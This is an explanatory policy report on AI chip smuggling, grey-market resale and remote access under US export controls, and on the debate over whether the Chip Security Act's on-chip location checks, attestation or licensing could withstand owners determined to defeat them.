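# AI chip smuggling, resale and remote access, and whether on-chip controls could withstand them

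## AI chips, export controls and the mechanisms proposed

The United States restricts who may buy the most powerful AI chips, mainly to keep them from companies in China. Some still reach Chinese buyers through smuggling and resale, and Chinese companies rent others in data centres abroad. Members of Congress and researchers have proposed building part of the enforcement into the chips, so that a chip would prove where it is, report what its owner uses it for, or stop working without a valid licence. Specialists disagree about whether such functions could withstand an owner determined to defeat them and how much they would burden everyone else.

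### From the chip designer to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres. Engineers also call it an accelerator or a data-centre GPU, because its design descends from the graphics processors in gaming computers. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of those multiplications at once. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank study of chip supply, lists the chip's components: a logic die that does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and the advanced packaging that joins the two.

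Nvidia is the best-known designer, and its product generations matter for the law. The Hopper chips (H100 and H200) came before Blackwell (B200 and B300), and Rubin follows Blackwell. Because the generations differ so much in speed, researchers often count in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing power as a multiple of one H100. The chips are small and expensive. IFP cites reported prices of about $27,000 for an H200 on Chinese orders and $30,000 to $34,000 on US online markets. For large jobs, owners wire many chips together. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 describes a Blackwell system that connects 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled unit.

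The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) maps the routes by which the chips then reach users. Some customers buy from Nvidia directly, while others buy complete servers from a builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Distributors lengthen the chain, because the few big ones (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) rarely deal with end customers. They supply many resellers, which are mostly small and scattered across the world. The last buyer may be a company, a university or a cloud provider that rents the chips to its own customers.

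In its accounts, Nvidia separates direct customers from indirect customers, who buy its products through the direct ones. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. Nvidia therefore knows whom it invoices, but not necessarily who uses the chips.

Chips are hard to track once sold, partly because a seller normally has a contract only with its own buyer, not with later ones. In 2024, exporters and Commerce Department officials had no reliable way to tell who held a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Government records do not show this either. Licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, Avellar and Grunewald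 point out, and most owners have no duty to keep an inventory log that an inspector could compare with the chips in the racks.

The law also limits the maker's liability. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to send the chips to an unauthorised place or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, has narrowed this exception somewhat by requiring sellers to investigate warning signs and forbidding them to "self-blind" by avoiding information. Foreign resellers are themselves liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", but tracing the goods through a foreign company's records usually requires a foreign government's cooperation. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, interprets the BIS rules in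 its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) as requiring exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but still finds enforcement gaps at the intermediaries.

### The US rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed sweeping restrictions on AI chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened them to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips that BIS called "critical for military advantage", and it extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes more rules issued between December 2024 and the early days of the second Trump administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have sorted the whole world into licensing tiers.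 BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In spring 2025 the government also began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) then loosened the policy. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case, where it used to presume denial. It still presumes denial for anything faster, which in practice bars the Blackwell and Rubin generations. The latest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence to send advanced AI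 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

Under the January rule, a chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, a cap that IFP estimated would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The recipient must screen its remote users, and the applicant must list those from China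 and seven other places.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. A Chinese-headquartered company that wants H200s for a data centre in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, so it has a better chance of getting a licence for the same chips in Shanghai. The conditions consist mostly of certificates, promises and a test at the point of export. To find out what happens to the chips afterwards, BIS has to rely on the recipient's word or send someone to check.

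### Smuggling, diversion, grey-market resale and remote access

News reports often run these four terms together, though the law treats them differently.

Smuggling means moving chips across a border illegally, usually with false paperwork. A trader who ships a crate of B300 servers to Shenzhen and declares it as kitchen equipment is smuggling. US law forbids this regardless of the trader's nationality. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions.

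Diversion is the wider term, for moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not cover. It need not involve a border. Suppose a hospital in Kuala Lumpur obtains a licence for 64 chips to analyse scans, then hands them to the local branch of a Chinese-headquartered company across town. That is illegal too, because the US rules cover transfers within a country as well as exports. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the total of alleged diverted or missing chips at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (The January rule and IFP also speak of diverting chips or factory capacity from American customers, which is an unrelated matter.)

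Grey-market resale is trade in genuine chips outside the maker's authorised channels, and much of it is lawful. Suppose a German start-up goes bankrupt and its liquidator sells 200 used H100s to a broker, who sells them to a Dutch university. The warranty may lapse, but nobody has broken an export rule. The same sale becomes illegal if the broker knows, or ignores plain signs, that the university is acting for a barred buyer. When TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions* appeared, Chinese law did not forbid people to buy and sell the restricted chips within China. Lee and Li reported in the trade paper DIGITIMES Asia that by mid-2025 Chinese vendors were openly promoting B200s on TikTok and RedNote.

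Remote access means using chips in another country over a network. A Beijing company could rent 2,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them from its own offices without importing any chips. For years US export controls did not restrict this. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

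The November 2026 rule narrows that position. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 rates a little under 16,000 TPP, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them, and the invented Beijing company is well over it. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and one that served them before the rule has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run. It is meant to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule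 Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of what BIS now asserts about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so the lawfulness of past rentals may also be disputed.

### Chip keys, signed firmware and attestation

An on-chip mechanism is a function in a chip's hardware or firmware that reports on or limits the chip's use. CNAS and others call it a hardware-enabled mechanism. The proposed mechanisms build on security features that Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have in some form.

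A chip key is a secret number unique to each chip. A remote computer sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the computer checks the signature against public information that matches the key. Only the chip with that key could have produced the signature, and the key never leaves the hardware.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs a chip. The maker attaches a digital signature to every version it releases, and the chip checks the signature before loading anything, so an altered version should not run. Apple uses a similar check to keep unauthorised software off iPhones.

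Attestation combines these features. A chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware or workload, which a remote party can check. Google uses a version of this to confirm remotely that machines in its data centres have not been compromised. The statement is reliable only if the signing key is secret and the firmware that produces it has not been tampered with.

In the form of location verification that researchers most often propose, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends a chip a request and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China.

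With usage attestation, a chip would measure its own work (elapsed time, arithmetic operations, power, data moved to memory) and sign the readings. A cloud provider or regulator could then tell whether someone had run a large training job, without seeing the code or the data. CNAS judges that high-end chips already contain much of the hardware for these measurements.

Under firmware licensing, a chip runs at full power only while it holds a valid signed licence. The licence expires after a set time or amount of computation, and the chip then slows down or stops. CNAS, which calls this offline licensing, stresses that it does not imply the ability to shut chips down remotely at will.

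Location verification and usage attestation only produce information, which someone still has to act on. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond to a landmark server. Any such scheme therefore also needs a rule for how to treat chips that don't respond. Under firmware licensing, by contrast, a chip that gets no renewal eventually stops being useful. This makes licensing the more powerful proposal, but it also gives the holder of a diverted chip much more reason to attack the mechanism.

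### The holder of the chip as adversary

Most of this technology was designed to protect the owner of a device. An iPhone's owner, for example, wants its security module to work, and the attacker is a thief or a stranger on the network. A cloud company guards the building that houses its hardware. Under export controls, the person with the strongest motive to defeat the mechanism may be the one who has the chip. That person can work on it behind locked doors for months, use laboratory equipment, and buy more chips to practise on. The government of the country where the chip is located may not want to help BIS.

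According to CNAS, existing products fall far short of this. Commercial mechanisms usually lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and the H100's protections could not withstand one. An attacker might extract the chip key, alter the firmware, tamper with the hardware around the protected function, or interfere with the network over which a server takes its measurements.

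The same reversal affects human inspections. In the case against three men connected with the server builder Super Micro, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China. One of the three, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November 2026; the Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

Like CNAS, Avellar and Grunewald would accept a mechanism that can be defeated, as long as defeating it costs too much or risks destroying the chip. Whether the cost is too high depends on how it scales with the number of chips. A buyer with 10,000 chips at $30,000 each has $300 million of hardware. An attack that costs $1 million to develop and then works on every chip would add a third of one per cent to the buyer's costs. An attack that takes a week of laboratory work per chip, and ruins some of them, might not be worth attempting.

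## The case for requiring checks on exported chips

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with seven colleagues from both parties, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, is its lead sponsor in the Senate. Its cosponsors include Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, campaigns for the bill through its advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund.

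Supporters argue that BIS cannot inspect enough sites, but that the chips already contain most of what a remote check needs. A check would make diversion costlier and riskier, even if a determined owner could sometimes defeat it. If the United States could be more certain where chips end up, it could sell more of them to buyers it trusts.

### What BIS can see and what the chips can do

BIS cannot easily tell where exported chips are, and CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that the agency also lacks the resources to stop smuggling. The paper quotes the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, who worried that the cases his staff catch are "just the tip of the iceberg".

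Another weakness of visits is that the host has some control over what the visitor sees. Nvidia met this problem at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China obtain the Nvidia chips it bought. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia "to look at some of the boxes". Huang added that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. A signed reply from each chip might have confirmed or removed the suspicion raised by the inspections.

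Foster told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contain much of the tracking technology, and independent experts the agency interviewed agreed. In S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), he proposed that data centres use cryptographic challenges to show that they still have their chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points to the attestation features that cloud providers already use. It argues that a software update could add timed pings to these features, which would locate a chip to within about 50 miles. It also cites working prototypes on H100s.

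Nvidia's position has been less clear. Foster says that its representatives told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In March 2026 Nvidia's trade association had called the mandate "potentially infeasible". Then, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its own monitoring software. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate,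 but it is not evidence of how well a check would work against an owner who has diverted the chips.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that a law is needed even though the maker can already do this, because companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. It quotes David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Nvidia made its announcement three days before Huang faced the Senate committee, which fits that account. The timing also suggests that political pressure can produce some checking without a law, though a company can drop a voluntary policy when the pressure eases.

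### Three versions of the Chip Security Act

As introduced in May 2025, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every controlled chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026 that allows a year and accepts several kinds of check. In June, Huizenga offered another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

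| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report to Congress at 210 days and a draft rule at 270 |
| Duty on Commerce | Require location verification | Require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, as far as practicable | The same, to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
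| Accepted means | Any feasible technique for verifying location | On-site audits, certification by a trusted company, timed pings, or other means | The same |
| Limiting what a chip can do | A study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | A clause protecting the chip's functionality | No instruction to require kill switches or geofencing |

The first text would have required every exported chip to support a location check. The largest change in the later texts is that Commerce could instead accept a periodic count of the chips in a data centre, or a statement from an American company that it still controls them. Supporters defend these alternatives because some data centres have no connection to outside networks, so their chips could not respond to a ping. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

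This flexibility has drawbacks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors come, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, also finds the deadlines far too long, though they are upper limits and Commerce could act sooner. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs the measure, says every exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June wording would allow this but not guarantee it.

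Much therefore depends on how willing Commerce is to impose strict checks. The text would allow them, but Commerce could probably also comply with audits and certificates. Its duty covers only techniques that it has recommended itself and that are feasible when the law takes effect. It could also waive all the requirements if it found, in consultation with three other departments, that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers cannot deal with competition from unchecked foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before doing so.

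The later versions also move away from controlling what a chip does. Foster's first plan, described to Reuters before the bill existed, included rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. The May 2025 bill left that out but required Commerce to study ways to verify workloads and to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips. The June amendment mentions neither subject, though Commerce may still examine any method it considers appropriate against unauthorised use. FDD Action (2026), another advocacy group that supports the bill, says the March clause ensures that the required mechanisms do not affect how a chip works.

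The CAIS Action Fund goes further and describes the Act as explicitly forbidding backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June wording is weaker. It does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would disable a chip outside an approved area), mechanisms that meaningfully undermine its security, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But it does not prohibit any of these things. A neighbouring clause preserves all of Commerce's enforcement powers under other laws, and a manufacturer could still install such a mechanism voluntarily.

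The group's assurance about surveillance also leaves out powers that both the May and June texts give Commerce. The group describes a system in which companies hold the location data and notify the government only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under both texts, Commerce could itself verify an exported chip's ownership and location, keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and demand the information it needs for that record. Under the June text, the final rule may also require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. That would cover a chip that stops responding. The May bill did not clearly cover this case, because it required reports only when there was credible information that something was wrong.

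The mandate mostly doesn't cover chips already abroad. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip that stays with its current owner needs no check. The hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts as allegedly diverted or missing would be unaffected unless Nvidia voluntarily extended its software to them and their holders installed it.

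### The Act and the 2027 defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. Supporters then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a July report carried by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the leading package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three in August, when conservative groups wrote to House leaders to support them. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version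 of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

The Megaspeed affair then strengthened the case for the bills. News organisations reported in November that Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson describing "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports. The sponsors still needed the approval of one lawmaker, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December Politico reported that he had signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott opened that day's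 hearing with Huang by saying of chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures. As of 4 December they had not released the final text, which Bloomberg expected within days. Faisal says the Chip Security Act's part of the package requires "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the bill apparently still allows alternatives to pings. Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it. If he signed the June wording on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its report by the end of July 2027 and publish a draft rule by late September. The requirement itself could come as late as the end of 2027.

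### Whether an imperfect check would deter smugglers

Like CNAS, supporters could accept a mechanism that a chip's owner can defeat, provided that it reduces the profit from smuggling enough to deter it. Whether a given check does so depends on how much smugglers earn.

Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for *c* dollars and sells it for *p*. With probability *q*, the check exposes the deal before the buyer pays, and the smuggler loses the chip and suffers a penalty worth *F*. The expected profit is (1 − *q*)*p* − *c* − *qF*. It falls to zero when

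*q* = (*p* − *c*) / (*p* + *F*).

If a smuggler buys a chip for a hypothetical $30,000, resells it for $33,000 and faces no penalty, a 9% chance of exposure wipes out the expected profit. That threshold rises to 33% at a resale price of $45,000 and 50% at $60,000. A penalty worth $30,000 per chip lowers the 33% threshold to 20%. A weak check therefore deters smuggling if margins are thin, or if penalties are heavy and likely to reach the people who profit. With high margins and light penalties, a check would have to catch a large share of shipments.

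The public figures aren't enough to work out smugglers' actual profit margin. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. That estimate gives the value of the chips but doesn't include what the smugglers paid for them or spent on transport, bribes and false papers.

The formula also overstates the check's deterrent effect, because it assumes that the alarm comes before the buyer pays. A location check normally raises the alarm once a chip has moved or gone silent, and the buyer may have paid by then. The smuggler then stands to lose future supply. For example, a reseller might make $15,000 on each diverted chip and have a business worth $2 million if it stayed honest. If the first missed check ends that business, diverting 100 chips for $1.5 million would not be worthwhile, but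 diverting 1,000 for $15 million would be. Location checks should therefore work best on companies that expect legitimate orders for years to come, such as established server builders and large cloud providers. They should work least well on a small trader who can make one big purchase and disappear, unless sellers limit first orders or prosecutors can reach the trader.

The bill promises to leave chips working, and the CAIS Action Fund assures owners that a chip with timed pings would run AI workloads exactly as before, even after someone moved it. A diverted chip would therefore be worth as much as ever to a buyer in China. The check raises the smuggler's risk but, unlike Foster's original plan to stop unlicensed chips from booting, does not lower the price the buyer will pay. If Chinese buyers badly want the chips, smugglers can charge them more to make up for some of the added risk, so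 the check works like a tax. Sales then fall only as far as buyers switch to Chinese or rented chips.

A tax of that kind might still be worthwhile. It would make each diverted chip more expensive, and BIS could use a list of chips that had stopped responding to decide where to send its few inspectors. The CAIS Action Fund counts this among the main benefits. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds may test whether checks work before any law takes effect. If checks deter smuggling, the price of smuggled chips in China should rise relative to the price elsewhere, and fewer chips should go missing from companies the requirement covers than from those it doesn't. If smugglers' margins are wide, their prices and volumes may hardly change.

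### Whether verification would widen trade

Supporters also present the Act as a way to export more. The CAIS Action Fund argues that when BIS cannot tell where chips go, it must either restrict sales to whole regions, which pushes those countries towards Chinese suppliers, or allow the sales and accept that some chips will reach China. With verification, the Fund argues, BIS could allow sales freely to buyers who can show that they still have their chips. Cotton made the same case in May 2025, saying that with security measures the United States could "continue to expand access to U.S. technology", as ExecutiveGov (2025) reported.

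Checks might help buyers get exemptions from export rules such as BIS's new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. For example, a Malaysian university that could prove every month that its 500 chips were still on campus would have a fair claim to an exemption.

No version of the bill would guarantee exporters looser rules in return for the checks. The May 2025 bill mentioned "streamlined and larger shipments" only as a hope, in an opening statement of opinion that has no legal force. The June amendment would require Commerce to tell Congress of any changes it recommends to make the export rules more flexible for chips with security mechanisms, but Commerce could recommend none and would not have to carry out any it did recommend. Exporters would therefore bear the cost of mandatory checks before they knew whether the rules would be relaxed.

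The argument also assumes that uncertainty about location is what holds BIS back. That may be true for a university or a hospital, but BIS may know where every chip is in a large Johor data centre that rents chips to Chinese companies and still object to the customers. That concern is behind its new remote-access rule. The CAIS Action Fund itself stresses that the Act would verify where chips are, not what they compute.

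Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the objection that foreign governments could distrust tracked chips and turn away from American technology, which would defeat the purpose. Verification would widen trade only if it gave easier access to more buyers than it drove away. The supporters' case would be stronger if the final law, or BIS in applying it, guaranteed a specific exemption in return for a specific check, because buyers could then weigh the exemption against the check.

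## The case against a mandate

Critics of the Chip Security Act make two different arguments, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. Chipmakers and some cybersecurity groups argue that built-in checks would expose honest customers to attack and drive them away. Some hardware security specialists worry more that the checks would fail against dishonest owners and that officials would rely on them anyway.

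Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led what CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes as an aggressive lobbying push for chip sales to China. In June 2026, six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders to endorse the Act. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that one of them, GeoComply, already checks customers' locations for streaming and betting companies.

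### Whether a check would give attackers a way in

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) gives the fullest version of the chipmakers' security argument. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. Nvidia says its chips have neither, and that adding them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares a kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. A kill switch would deliberately add a weakness to processors, whereas engineers normally hurry to remove weaknesses, as they did with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws.

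Nvidia lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles among the things that run on its processors. Most of these have little to do with the bill, which covers data-centre chips and leaves out consumer hardware, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank critical of the mandate, notes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. But hospitals and governments also use data centres, so the underlying worry still applies.

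The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which promotes security standards, extends the argument to location checks. Chipmakers sell the same models to the American government and its allies, so an attacker who broke the mechanism might learn where sensitive systems are, or use it as an entry point to disrupt them. Chips also stay in service for years, so older ones could keep a weakness even after regulators improved the standard.

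The severity of these dangers depends on what the function can do. A timed ping reveals roughly where a chip is, but a licence check can stop the chip from working, so a stolen signing key or a failed licence server could halt thousands of them. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a ping would use existing authenticated channels and could not read data. An attacker who could forge Nvidia's signature on firmware could already do great damage, so the extra risk from a ping comes mainly from errors in the new code and from the records it creates. A thief would learn far less from a single ping than from the list of exported chips that Commerce could keep. Allied governments' chips would be on that list, so those governments have more reason to worry than American agencies that buy domestically.

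The Fund also tries to rebut Nvidia by quoting the company's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Fund leaves out the word "optional", which begins the sentence in Nvidia's statement. The omission matters because a legal mandate isn't optional, and a check that the owner could switch off without consequence would catch nobody. Nvidia itself has since moved away from keeping such features optional, by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

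Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both cite the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt calls while letting the government decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it. The CAIS Action Fund answers that Clipper needed new hardware, used secret algorithms and exposed what people said, none of which is true of a timed ping. That is a fair distinction. The comparison also fits the opponents' argument less well than they suggest, because Blaze's flaw let owners escape the control, which is what the hardware-security sceptics fear, but did not let outsiders listen in.

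Nvidia's warning about kill switches applies to designs that researchers have proposed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each of which separately checks for current authorisation. Spreading the check across the chip would make it harder for an owner to bypass. This would not protect the owner from whoever issues the authorisations, although the paper also mentions schemes that would require several parties to agree.

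The bill does not require anything like this, but Foster plans to introduce a stricter one in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Opponents who see location checks as a first step towards control therefore have some grounds for that view, though Congress would have to pass the second bill too.

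### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in early March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). Three weeks later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the version that also accepts audits and certificates, so part of his objection concerns a requirement the bill no longer contains. Perlo reports that the SIA still opposed the bill in June.

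That position is hard to reconcile with Foster's account that Nvidia privately called the measures feasible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review noted this went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody has confirmed his account. However, the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia also confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling.

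Both sides may be right, because they use "feasible" to mean different things. Prototypes on H100s have shown that a chip can answer a timed, signed request. That doesn't establish that the system would work month after month for millions of chips in every kind of data centre, or that it would expose an owner who had secretly resold the chips. Foster's quotation doesn't make clear which of these Nvidia's representatives meant.

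Supporters point to Google as evidence that tracking works at scale. Two sources told Reuters that its parent company, Alphabet, tracks its in-house AI chips across all its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is useful evidence about scale, but weaker evidence that tracking would work with an uncooperative owner, because Google owns the chips and has every reason to want the tracking to work.

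Even with cooperative owners, false alarms could be a problem. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres have little or no outside connection. A silent chip may just be switched off or offline. Suppose two million exported chips are subject to checks, 1% of them are silent for innocent reasons, and another 2,000 are silent because smugglers have diverted them. Investigators would have about 22,000 silent chips to consider, of which one in eleven was diverted. With more work, they could improve those odds by looking for batches of silent chips, because faults tend to be scattered while a smuggler may remove a whole delivery at once.

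The direct costs look small. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is less than 0.01% of Nvidia's annual revenue, which exceeds $216 billion. CSIS expects further costs for audits, incident response and compliance staff, but does not estimate them. The SIA gives no figure either, so its description of the measures as "costly" is hard to test.

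Transformer reports that in July 2025 the SIA and other trade associations asked for a full technical review before any legislation. CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead one. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as proof that the idea is untested. The Fund has a point, but a trial with published results could solve this problem and need not delay a law by years. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds could serve as that trial if the company disclosed how many chips fail to report each month and how many of those failures have innocent causes.

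### Whether customers would turn away

Even a perfectly safe mechanism could reduce chip sales if foreign buyers believed it served the US government. The SIA warns that hurried legislation risks "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Transformer suggests that tracking and backdoors pose the same commercial problem for Nvidia, because overseas customers may distrust a chip with either.

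China provides the best-known example. In July 2025, weeks after the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from American experts that someone could track users through the chips or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia issued its August statement the following week, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consultancy, was "skeptical" that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor, according to a comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

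A regulator used discussion of tracking against Nvidia even though no law required tracking at the time. When supporters argue that a mandate is practical because the chips already contain most of the technology, they also give Beijing material for its accusations.

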